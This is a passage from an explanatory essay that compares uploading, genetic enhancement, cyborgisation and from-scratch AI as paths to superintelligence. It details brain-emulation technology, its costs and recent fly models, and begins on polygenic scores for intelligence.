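# Biological and Nonbiological Paths to Posthuman Superintelligence: Uploading, Genetic Enhancement and Cyborgisation Compared

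## Two conceptions of posthuman superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated since the 1960s how one might arise, and most of their answers describe one of two kinds of being. The first is a biological descendant of humanity, with rewritten genes and digital devices that help it think. The second is a digital mind, which engineers either build from scratch or copy from a human brain.

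Three technologies start from human beings. Genetic enhancement raises ability by choosing or changing DNA, in embryos or in living people. Cyborgisation joins digital devices or software to a living brain so closely that they work as one system. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, scans a brain in detail and runs a working model of it, an emulation, on a computer. A fourth route is to build artificial intelligence without starting from a human brain.

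### Superintelligence, posthuman, substrate

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, gave an early definition of superintelligence in a mailing-list post, *FAQ: superintelligence*. Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else would not qualify. The definition doesn't require the intellect to be conscious or made of any particular material, so a digital computer, a network of computers or a human brain with extra circuitry could all qualify.

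In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind can do, only much faster. His example from 1998 is an upload running at a thousand times the rate of a biological brain. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in about nine hours, and the outside world would seem to it to move a thousand times more slowly.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general domains. Firms and governments are already collective intelligences, but none comes close to that level. Bostrom suggests that a biological version could consist of a large population of genetically selected people, each about as able as the cleverest person who has ever lived, with education and communications to match.

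A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom argued in 1998 that a dog's brain would not do what a human brain does, however much it was sped up. Similarly, there may be minds that no human brain could match at any speed. He added that the line between greater speed and better quality might not be clear-cut.

The differences between these forms may matter less in the long run. *Superintelligence 5*, from a 2014 series of reading-group notes on the book, summarises Bostrom's view that each form could eventually produce the others. For instance, a very fast mind of ordinary quality could spend subjective centuries designing a better one.

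"Posthuman" is a looser word, broadly meaning a being that comes after present humans and greatly exceeds their capacities. Writers differ on whether it must also descend from them. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity (health span, cognition or emotional disposition) far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology, as reported in Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013). By this definition, someone who stayed healthy for five hundred years with an ordinary mind would be posthuman but not superintelligent.

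David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, prefers to define posthumans by ancestry, as descendants of present humans that are no longer human because of a history of technical alteration. He uses "descent" very broadly. Uploads and artificial intelligences count, as do cloned or gene-edited children, because all of them come from the same network of people, languages and machines. His definition also doesn't require posthumans to be an improvement on humans. His example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective with great technical power whose members have lost the ability to reflect and act for themselves.

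There is good reason to use "descendant" in the wide sense, because a definition limited to biological children would rule out uploads as humanity's successors by wording alone. But the wide sense also makes an AI with no human template a descendant in the same way as an enhanced child, so Roden's definition alone cannot distinguish the paths.

The substrate of a mind is the physical material on which it runs, such as brain tissue or computer chips. *Superintelligence 5* gives figures suggesting that electronic components can work about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster, and a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Software is also easy to copy and edit. In a September 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom concludes that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex, however enhanced.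 His conclusion leaves open whether a machine could have experiences.

### Pearce's contrast

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the British philosopher David Pearce (2012) distinguishes sharply between two conceptions of posthuman superintelligence. The first is "our supersentient, cybernetically enhanced, genetically rewritten biological descendants". The second is nonbiological, and might be either an ecosystem of digital minds, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts, or a single dominant system, as predicted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

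The biological side covers two processes. Pearce estimates that changes to the germline, the DNA that parents pass to their children, would add up over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. He expects much faster growth from people who edit the genes of their own living bodies and brains, then use the added ability to plan the next edit. He readily grants that the digital side starts with advantages, since software runs fast, can be copied without limit, and is easy to edit, test and debug.

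Pearce calls his contrast convenient but possibly simplistic, and warns that the opposition of biological and nonbiological "may prove another false dichotomy", because the two would gradually merge. Genetic enhancement makes human biology something people design, and chips carrying narrow AI (AI that is good at limited tasks) would work inside the enhanced body. People would use AI to simulate a genetic change before making it, and the smarter people who resulted would have better AI for the next round. He thinks humanity's more likely fate is "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement".

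The warning is narrower than it first appears. Pearce lets devices mingle with flesh, but he insists that an organic network of neurons stays at the centre and has the experiences, with the digital parts as its instruments. He holds that digital computers cannot be conscious, so he does not see a mind made only of software as a further step along the same line. He removes the boundary between bodies and tools but keeps a sharp one between organic and digital minds.

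Eight years later, Pearce's *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020) sorts the possible futures differently, into replacement, fusion and co-evolution. In replacement, self-improving software sets off a very rapid rise in machine intelligence, and slow-thinking humans become irrelevant. Pearce attributes this picture to the mathematician I. J. Good and to MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also mentions a version from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who foresees a war between humans and machines that kills billions.

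In fusion, the future Kurzweil describes, implants join human minds to AI, and around mid-century people learn to scan and upload themselves, until the difference between biological and nonbiological machines effectively disappears. Co-evolution is the closest of the three to the 2012 essay's symbiosis, in which people remain organic at the core while they and their machines improve each other.

### Earlier versions of the contrast

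The main ideas were already old by 2012, since Good had published the central argument in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion.

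Good wrote about machines, but little of his reasoning depends on that. A commenter on *SRG 4*, another instalment of the reading-group notes, replaced "machine" with "person" in the passage and asked whether it still worked. One reply was that even somebody far above John von Neumann would lack the time and memory to become expert in every field. Another was that a wasp could be far superior to all other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computing machine, let alone a greater intelligence. The wasp objection applies equally to Good's original argument, but the shortage of time and memory is more of a problem for a person, who cannot add storage or run a second copy of herself.

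In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that technology for producing greater-than-human intelligence would end human dominance of the planet and begin a posthuman era. He thought this technology could be artificial intelligence, which creates new minds, or intelligence amplification, which strengthens existing ones. Roden reads the argument as applying to either, provided the technology is extendible, meaning that improving it yields corresponding increases in the intelligence it produces. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, Roden notes that ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children.

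In a post of August 1998, Bostrom wrote that transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, tend to hope that they will grow into superintelligences themselves. He listed uploading and gradually augmenting the biological brain with drugs, software tools and eventually implants as two ways of doing this, but did not include genetic engineering.

In the replies, one reader likened the choice between biological and technological means to the rival factions in Bruce Sterling's science fiction, the "shapers", who remake their biology, and the "mechs", who rebuild themselves with machinery. Hal Finney (1998), in *Re: Super intelligences*, answered that ordinary bodies, cyborgs and robots lie on a continuum with no natural dividing line, and he saw no lasting use in classifying the means this way. Finney thus rejected the dichotomy fourteen years before Pearce did. He also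 did not make Pearce's exception for consciousness, since he saw nothing to stop an uploaded mind from moving some or all of its consciousness into robot bodies.

By 2014 Bostrom had identified five paths to superintelligence, and he assesses each in *Superintelligence*. He considers artificial intelligence the most plausible, as Brundage notes in the review *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). It could also arrive with little warning, because only one idea might be missing. Whole brain emulation could lead to full superintelligence too. It requires far better scanning, image analysis and hardware, but no new theory of how thought works. Bostrom cited a rough estimate that emulation would arrive around mid-century, and did not expect it within fifteen years of writing.

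Bostrom thought biological enhancement could produce at least a weak form of superintelligence, though slowly, since enhanced children take about two decades to grow up. He thought brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or write signals to it, were unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because eyes and hands already connect people to computers at far less risk. Networks and organisations might amount to a collective superintelligence. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an article written during an internship at MIRI, shows arrows running from both biological enhancement and networks into AI and emulation, the only two paths in its diagrams that end in fully realised superintelligence.

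AI researchers disagreed sharply about emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation was included in the answers of 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, but none of the group drawn from the hundred most-cited AI authors included it.

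Bostrom ranks the paths differently by preference than by plausibility. In the article for The Conversation, he suggests that the most attractive path might be to enhance human cognition first, through genetic engineering and better institutions, so that more competent people oversee the arrival of machine superintelligence. He does not expect this to let humans keep up, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science and machines would overtake them sooner. In Pearce's conception, enhanced humans are themselves the superintelligence, whereas Bostrom wants them to build it.

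### Where uploading fits

Pearce's 2012 contrast combines two questions: whether the new mind descends from a human and what it runs on. The table lists the answers separately. Here, a mind "descends" from a human only if it begins as a human child or as a particular person, rather than as an engineer's design. This is a narrower sense than Roden's.

| Path | Does the mind descend from a human? | What does it run on? |
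|---|---|---|
| Genetic enhancement | Yes, as a child or as the same living person | Brain tissue |
| Cyborgisation | Yes, as the same living person | Brain tissue and chips |
| Uploading | Yes, as a copy of a person's brain | Chips |
| AI built from scratch | No | Chips |

Networks and organisations have no row because they are a way of connecting minds that could come from any of the four.

In the two-way division, superintelligences descended from humans have biological brains, and those that run on chips are not descended from humans. Genetic enhancement and AI built from scratch both fit this division. Cyborgisation fits less easily, though Pearce can accommodate it as long as the chips stay subordinate to the living brain. Uploading does not fit, because a sufficiently faithful emulation would keep the beliefs, desires and personality of a particular person, which arguably makes it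 a closer relation of that person than a gene-edited great-grandchild. Yet it would run on the same hardware as an AI that resembles nobody, with the same advantages of speed and copying. If uploads succeeded us, the answer to the question in Pearce's section title, "Will Humanity's Successors Also Be Our Descendants?", could be yes even though nothing organic remained.

Pearce can reply that an upload without consciousness is a record of someone rather than a descendant. The division would then depend entirely on his thesis about consciousness, and no longer on ancestry. His later scheme also handles uploading awkwardly. It groups uploading with brain implants under fusion, although an emulation contains no living brain that could fuse with anything.

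The "yes" in the uploading row also depends on how faithful the copy is. In The Conversation, Bostrom expects crude emulations to come before faithful ones and to produce a "distorted human-ish mind". Even before that, he expects emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI, programs that borrow principles from the brain without copying any particular person's. There is no obvious point between a faithful copy and a few borrowed principles at which a mind stops descending from a human.

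A mind's descent and substrate do not determine who benefits from its added intelligence. The bearer of the gains is the mind in which the added intelligence resides, while the beneficiary is whoever controls that intelligence or receives what it produces. If a company ran an upload as an unpaid researcher, the upload would be the bearer and the company the beneficiary. Even a bearer who stays free may be no better off. Roden, citing the philosopher Allen Buchanan, notes that enhancing a capacity makes it work more effectively without necessarily improving the life of the one who has it.

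## Uploading: from a scanned brain to a running emulation

An upload inherits a person's mind only if the method captures whatever in the brain produces that mind. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for doing this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the brain's internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail.

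A language model trained on somebody's diary is an example of a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain, so emulation has to start from the brain itself.

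Researchers don't agree on how much detail an emulation needs. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, lists the minimum components: a wiring diagram, some cells other than neurons, chemical influences such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all of them.

### From tissue to a running model

The first step is to preserve the brain soon after death. Technicians fix it with chemicals that stabilise the tissue and hold its cells in place. No later step can recover what decays before the chemicals reach it. The scan also destroys the tissue, so a team that later realised it should have recorded another protein could not scan the brain again.

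Next, the tissue has to be sliced thinly or expanded so that it can be imaged. For electron microscopy, machines cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. The greyscale images show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, but little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how a cell behaves. A damaged section can also interrupt the tracing of every neuron that passes through it.

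Expansion microscopy instead enlarges the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its fine structure. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which swells it to as much as twenty times its original width. A light microscope cannot normally resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, but after twentyfold swelling a 10-nanometre structure reaches that size. Fluorescent dyes can also mark particular proteins, which recovers some of the chemical information that electron microscopy misses. The main risk is that the tissue swells unevenly and distorts the wiring.

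The microscopes produce a very large stack of images. Software lines these up and follows each neuron from one image to the next. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two into one, so people check and correct its work. The result is the connectome, the complete map of which neurons connect to which.

To turn a connectome into a running emulation, modellers give each neuron an equation for how it responds to input, and each synapse an equation for how strongly it passes signals on. The connectome supplies only some of the values in these equations. The rest have to come from molecular labels or from recordings of living brains. Errors in these values are hard to detect because many different sets of values can reproduce the same recorded activity.

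A computer then solves all the equations together, in time steps of a fraction of a millisecond. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body to turn light, sound and touch into nerve signals and the model's output into movement. Researchers can then test the model by comparing the body's behaviour with the original animal's. If the two differ, the fault could lie in any of the earlier steps.

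### What it would take to scan a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and well over 100 trillion synapses (170 trillion is a common estimate) in a volume of roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres. That volume contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes 10 nanometres across. The best electron microscopes sustain a rate of about 200 million cubes a second, so imaging the whole brain would take one microscope about 190,000 years, or 190,000 microscopes one year. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would need 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes of storage (2 to 2.8 zettabytes), compared with about one exabyte for a mouse brain.

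An estimate for the mouse provides a check on these figures. Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take twenty electron microscopes running in parallel for about five years. The whole project would take up to seventeen years. The imaging alone comes to about 100 microscope-years for a brain about 2,400 times smaller than ours. Scaled up to a human brain, that is about 240,000 microscope-years, which is reasonably close to the first figure.

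Wellcome estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. The best evidence on proofreading human tissue comes from a cubic millimetre of cortex, in which expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people.

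The true figure could be higher still, as Schons gives 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. Part of the difference may be that a small block of tissue contains only fragments of the longer neurons, so there is less of each one to check. The cost estimates differ too. Wellcome's range works out at $100 to $300 a neuron, while Schons puts proofreading for rodents at about $1,000. Any total for a whole mammalian brain is therefore very rough.

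Automation has improved the outlook since Wellcome's estimate. Google Research has released PATHFINDER, a tool that assesses whether two fragments would form a plausible neuron if joined. Schons credits it with reducing human proofreading about eightyfold, although even that reduction would leave nearly 4 billion hours of work for a human brain at the rate above. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that software can match scattered pieces of the same cell by colour.

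Schons thinks a first mouse connectome made with these tools and expansion microscopy could cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. Extrapolating from current equipment prices, he estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each one after that tens of billions.

Expansion microscopy might also reduce the number of microscope-years, but this is more speculative. At the necessary resolution, a standard light microscope can image about 1.3 cubic millimetres of tissue a year, measured before expansion. This is slower than electron microscopy, and a human brain would take some 900,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues describe much faster light microscopes that have already imaged entire mouse brains, though too coarsely to trace the wiring. If optics about 56 times faster worked on fully expanded tissue, the total would fall to around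 16,000 microscope-years, but no microscope has yet combined that speed with the necessary resolution.

### Why the wiring is not enough

Neuroscientists usually write a connectome as a matrix *A*, in which the entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) points out that this leaves out a great deal: the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives, and the electrical properties of the receiving neuron.

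The simplest way to fill the gaps is to treat every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Its voltage *V* leaks back towards a resting value while incoming signals *I* push it up or down:

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*rest) + *I*

Here τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Each neuron it connects to then receives a push proportional to the number of synapses between them, positive for excitatory connections and negative for inhibitory ones. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fruit fly's brain this way in 2024. Mineault explains that every neuron in the model has the same threshold and time constant, and that the researchers used trial and error to find a single constant that converts synapse counts into connection strengths for the whole brain.

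Neurons also communicate by routes that no wiring diagram shows. In one experiment on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, researchers activated individual neurons with light and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons release molecules that act on cells they share no synapse with. The worm has over 300 such signalling peptides, and no simulation of it includes them.

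All of this concerns fast signalling, which is better understood than learning. The equations for how a neuron responds to input over milliseconds have held up through decades of experiments, and the missing numbers can at least be measured in principle. In learning, synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain forms and removes connections over days and weeks. These changes depend on chains of chemical reactions, which genes are active, and the production of new proteins.

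Most models leave out the slow changes, which makes them "frozen". A frozen emulation of a person might manage a short conversation, since it would still have the memories stored in its wiring, but it would form no lasting memory of the conversation. It also could not learn a new skill with practice, which even people with severe amnesia can usually do. It would therefore be of little use for research or any other work that builds on earlier progress.

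The learning rules are hard to find because nobody can watch them operate in enough detail. Electron and expansion microscopy destroy the tissue, so they capture each synapse at a single moment. Neurons in a dish allow repeated measurements, but they may not behave as they would in a living brain.

One possible brute-force solution is to grow neurons of known types, stimulate each in a controlled way, fix it after a set time and record how its molecules had changed. At around $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows which is closer to the number needed. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rules regardless of its surroundings, but many more would be needed if the rules depend heavily on context. Researchers would also have to wait one to three months in each round for the neurons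 to mature.

There is some indirect evidence that the learning rules would have to be quite accurate. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all affect mood or memory by altering the brain's chemistry, while some patients can still think and speak after losing a considerable amount of brain tissue. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore be recognisable as the original person at first and then gradually become less like them, somewhat as a person might change on a drug they could never stop taking.

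Only part of the expense would recur with each upload. People differ mainly in their wiring, and probably much less in the rules by which it changes, so once researchers knew the rules, they could reuse most of them. Each new person would still need a new scan.

### The state of the art, from worm to mouse

The table shows how much of each nervous system researchers have mapped at the level of synapses, and how much of its activity they have recorded. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

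| Organism | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | About half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete in both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons |
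| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Small samples from patients |

Researchers published the connectome of the worm C. elegans in 1986 but still have no complete emulation of it. Critics of brain emulation often cite this, and it is a fair objection to the idea that mapping a brain is most of the work of emulating it. Part of the reason is that a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second, which makes it hard to track individual neurons under a microscope. Researchers have lacked the recordings they would need to set the model's parameters.

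BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, is the most advanced attempt so far. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, inside a simulated body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a chemical source as real worms do. Its developers compared five of the model neurons with electrical recordings from real ones, and the pattern of activity across the network with calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow. However, they had tuned the synapses to reproduce the recorded activity, so the match across the network is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. BAAIWorm also has only one behaviour and cannot learn.

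Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Under the 2008 definitions, even a perfect version would be a simulation, because the networks learn patterns in the activity without reproducing what causes them.

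The fruit fly has the best combination of a complete map and a working model. Shiu's model uses the wiring of an entire female fly brain, which took 33 person-years to proofread. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the neurons that control feeding. In tests on real flies, the model's predictions for feeding and grooming were reasonably accurate. The model does not fly, court or learn, and Schons notes that the researchers kept most of the virtual brain silent to get a clear feeding response.

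In September 2026 an international team published a map of the male fly's central nervous system, containing over 166,000 neurons. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it includes the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Earlier whole-brain maps stopped at the neck, so modellers had to guess how signals from the brain would move the body. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) says the new map also allows the first synapse-level comparison of male and female brains.

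Researchers at Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Nobody has done this for a whole fly brain. Having both kinds of data from one animal lets modellers fit a model based on its wiring to some of its recorded activity, then test the model on the rest. The project has cost over $10 million since 2019. Its recordings were released in 2025 as a public benchmark for predicting neural activity, but in September 2026 Live Science still listed a larval zebrafish map as a near-term aim. Meanwhile, models based on partial wiring have correctly predicted how the fish's brain holds its eyes in position.

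Work on the mouse is much less complete. The cubic millimetre of visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, describes a model of 230,000 neurons in one part of the visual cortex. Software has to infer much of the wiring in such models from statistical patterns, so they are not copies of any particular mouse's brain.

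Recording is likely to remain the harder problem for mammals. Researchers can take as long as they need to image dead tissue, but living neurons deep inside a brain are difficult to observe without damaging the surrounding tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, then applying what they learn to larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative. If it fails, even a complete map of a human brain would not be enough to build an emulation.

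### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had gone much further than any of these projects. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, described the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He did not explain which behaviours the company had compared or how it had scored them, but he acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories.

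Two days later, the company, Eon Systems, published a much more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the work as an integration of existing parts. The team connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar on the fly's legs activates taste neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and the program uses the activity of a few of them to make the virtual fly turn, speed up, groom or eat.

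Separate controllers, not the fly's wiring, produce the leg movements. Other researchers had trained these controllers to imitate how real flies walk, and the team modified them slightly. The team also chose by hand how strongly each brain signal affects the body. Eon Systems describes the visual input as somewhat "decorative", because it has little influence on what the fly does, and says that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. Shiu's model had already produced feeding and grooming responses without a body.

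The demonstration shows that a model based on a connectome can guide a simulated body through several recognisable behaviours. But viewers cannot tell from the video how much the connectome contributes, since the trained controllers would probably make the body walk convincingly even with a far simpler brain. Scrambling the wiring to see which behaviours disappeared would be a useful test, but the company does not report doing this in either of its accounts. "Uploaded" is a misleading word for a model with no learning, few senses and a hand-made link to its body. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports research on brain emulation, responded to the publicity by asking for careful definitions and agreed measures of success.

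Similar claims spread in September, when hobbyists used the new male map to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of a fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said the fly had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault says "we have not uploaded flies", though he thinks the nerve cord in the new map could make simulations much better.

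### The computing bill

In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that the model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. The team had no connectome, so it estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. It also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the realistic number. Because of these limitations, the simulation is better evidence about supercomputers than about brains.

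A more detailed emulation would divide each neuron into five electrically distinct compartments and update everything 10,000 times a second. One such neuron takes about 3.45 million operations a second, and one synapse takes about 80,000. For the whole brain this gives:

- neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

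The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98% of it. Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs about 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second. Its much higher advertised speeds apply to the dense matrix arithmetic of AI models, which brain models cannot use. Emulating one person in real time would therefore take just over 200,000 chips, not counting any long-term learning.

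That number may be much too high, because most of the work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so nearly all of the 10,000 updates per synapse each second change nothing of interest. A program could leave a synapse alone until a signal arrived, then calculate how far its state had decayed since the last one. This takes about 100 operations per signal. If each synapse receives one signal a second, updating all 170 trillion takes only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, far fewer than simulating the neurons. If the program also used less precise numbers, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, including the arithmetic for learning.

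Memory then becomes the limit. An idle synapse needs no computing, but its strength, connections and recent history still have to be stored in memory the chip can reach quickly. Emulating a whole brain that can learn takes about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation would need roughly 40,000 of them. Removing the weakest synapses could reduce that to 20,000, or perhaps 10,000.

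The estimate of 40,000 processors is more credible than 10,000, since nobody has shown that a detailed brain model behaves the same after losing most of its weak synapses. There is also little evidence on how well the method works across thousands of processors that must constantly exchange signals. Schons independently estimates 20,000 processors, but for the simplest kind of neuron, and he expects the processors to spend most of their time moving data. All these estimates would be too low if a faithful emulation had to track individual molecules.

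Even so, computing is probably not the main obstacle. The report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), concludes that a shortage of good experimental data is the main thing holding the field back. The history of the worm supports this, because an ordinary computer can easily simulate its 300 neurons.

### What an emulation gains over a brain

Speed is the most often mentioned advantage of emulations, but the first ones would offer rather little of it. The chips must compute each 0.1-millisecond step within 100 microseconds to run in real time, and within 10 microseconds to run at ten times human speed. If 20,000 chips share the work, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds per step for the arithmetic alone. This hardware therefore could not reach ten times human speed, though it might reach five.

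Adding chips would speed up the arithmetic at a higher price, but the chips would still need to communicate. At a hundred times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel from one chip to another and back. Bostrom's upload, which thinks a thousand times faster than a person, would need specialised hardware or a much simpler model of the brain. An emulation loses most of the speed advantage that electronics has over neurons because it needs many operations to reproduce what a neuron does in one.

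Copying is a more dependable gain. A team would have to scan a person only once, and could then start as many copies as it had hardware for. Each running copy would need its own 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, far more than almost any human expert charges. Storing a copy's 3.5 petabytes would cost around $70,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices of about $20 per terabyte per month, which is less than the cost of running it for two hours.

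Cheap storage makes it practical to save an emulation's state. An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and fully briefed on a problem, then start a hundred copies from that state and have each try a different approach. If a copy went wrong, the operator could go back to the saved version. A biological brain cannot be copied or restored this way. The copies could not easily combine what they had learned, however, because each one's synapses would have changed differently. They would have to explain their results to one another, as people do.

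Editing could in principle do the most to raise intelligence. Every synapse strength in an emulation is a number that someone could change, and changing it takes almost no computing. Testing whether the change has helped takes much more. The effects of a new learning rule might not show for months of subjective time, so a test at one to five times human speed would occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. It is also far from clear what to change, because researchers could build a faithful emulation by copying a brain's structure without understanding how that structure produces good ideas.

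A faithful emulation, by definition, reaches the same conclusions as the person it copies, for the same reasons and with the same mistakes. Until someone finds improvements that work, it is therefore only as clever as that person. The early gains would come from running it faster and running many copies. For example, a mathematician who could not understand a proof given unlimited time would still not understand it as an upload.

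Schons expects that researchers will have to combine data from many people to get enough coverage, and that the first human emulations will be generic brains without any individual's memories or personality.

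## Genetic enhancement: selecting and editing for intelligence

Genetic enhancement is meant to produce a better brain from the start, whereas a faithful emulation begins no cleverer than the person it copies. Enhancement doesn't require understanding how brains think. People already differ in intelligence, partly because of their genes, so researchers can identify DNA variants that tend to go with high test scores and then favour those variants.

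### How a polygenic score works

There is no single gene for intelligence. Thousands of common variants each shift it very slightly, and most of them are differences of one letter in the DNA. At each such site, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. In a genome-wide association study, researchers read these sites in hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much a trait changes with each extra copy. A polygenic score adds up the effects:

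score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

Here *x* is the number of copies of the variant a person has at a site, and *w* is the estimated effect of one copy. Parents tend to pass on neighbouring variants together, so software adjusts the weights to avoid counting one effect several times. A variant with no effect can also be given a weight because it lies near one that has an effect. This hardly matters for choosing between embryos, but it is a serious problem for editing them.

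Researchers then test the score on people outside the original study. *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) reported that the best scores for intelligence at the time explained about 5% of the variance (the trait's spread, measured as the square of its standard deviation). By 2025, scores for cognitive abilities explained up to 11%, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* (2025), a study of British twins.

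The accuracy of a polygenic score for intelligence is limited by the quality of the test data used to build it. IQ tests combine tasks such as vocabulary, memory and abstract reasoning, and people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Testers scale the combined result so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. But much of the genetic data comes from UK Biobank, a large British health study, whose reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people took it twice, the results correlated at only about 0.6. Ordinary IQ scores also vary, by an average of 8 points between two sittings a month apart, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*.

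IQ also leaves out much of what Bostrom included in superintelligence, such as wisdom and social skills. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates very strong genetic enhancement, wants to increase creativity, judgement and philosophical ability, and uses IQ as a "very imperfect but measurable and sufficient" proxy for them. Whether the proxy is sufficient depends on how well those abilities keep rising with IQ among the most able people, and there is little data on that group.

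### Why siblings are harder to tell apart

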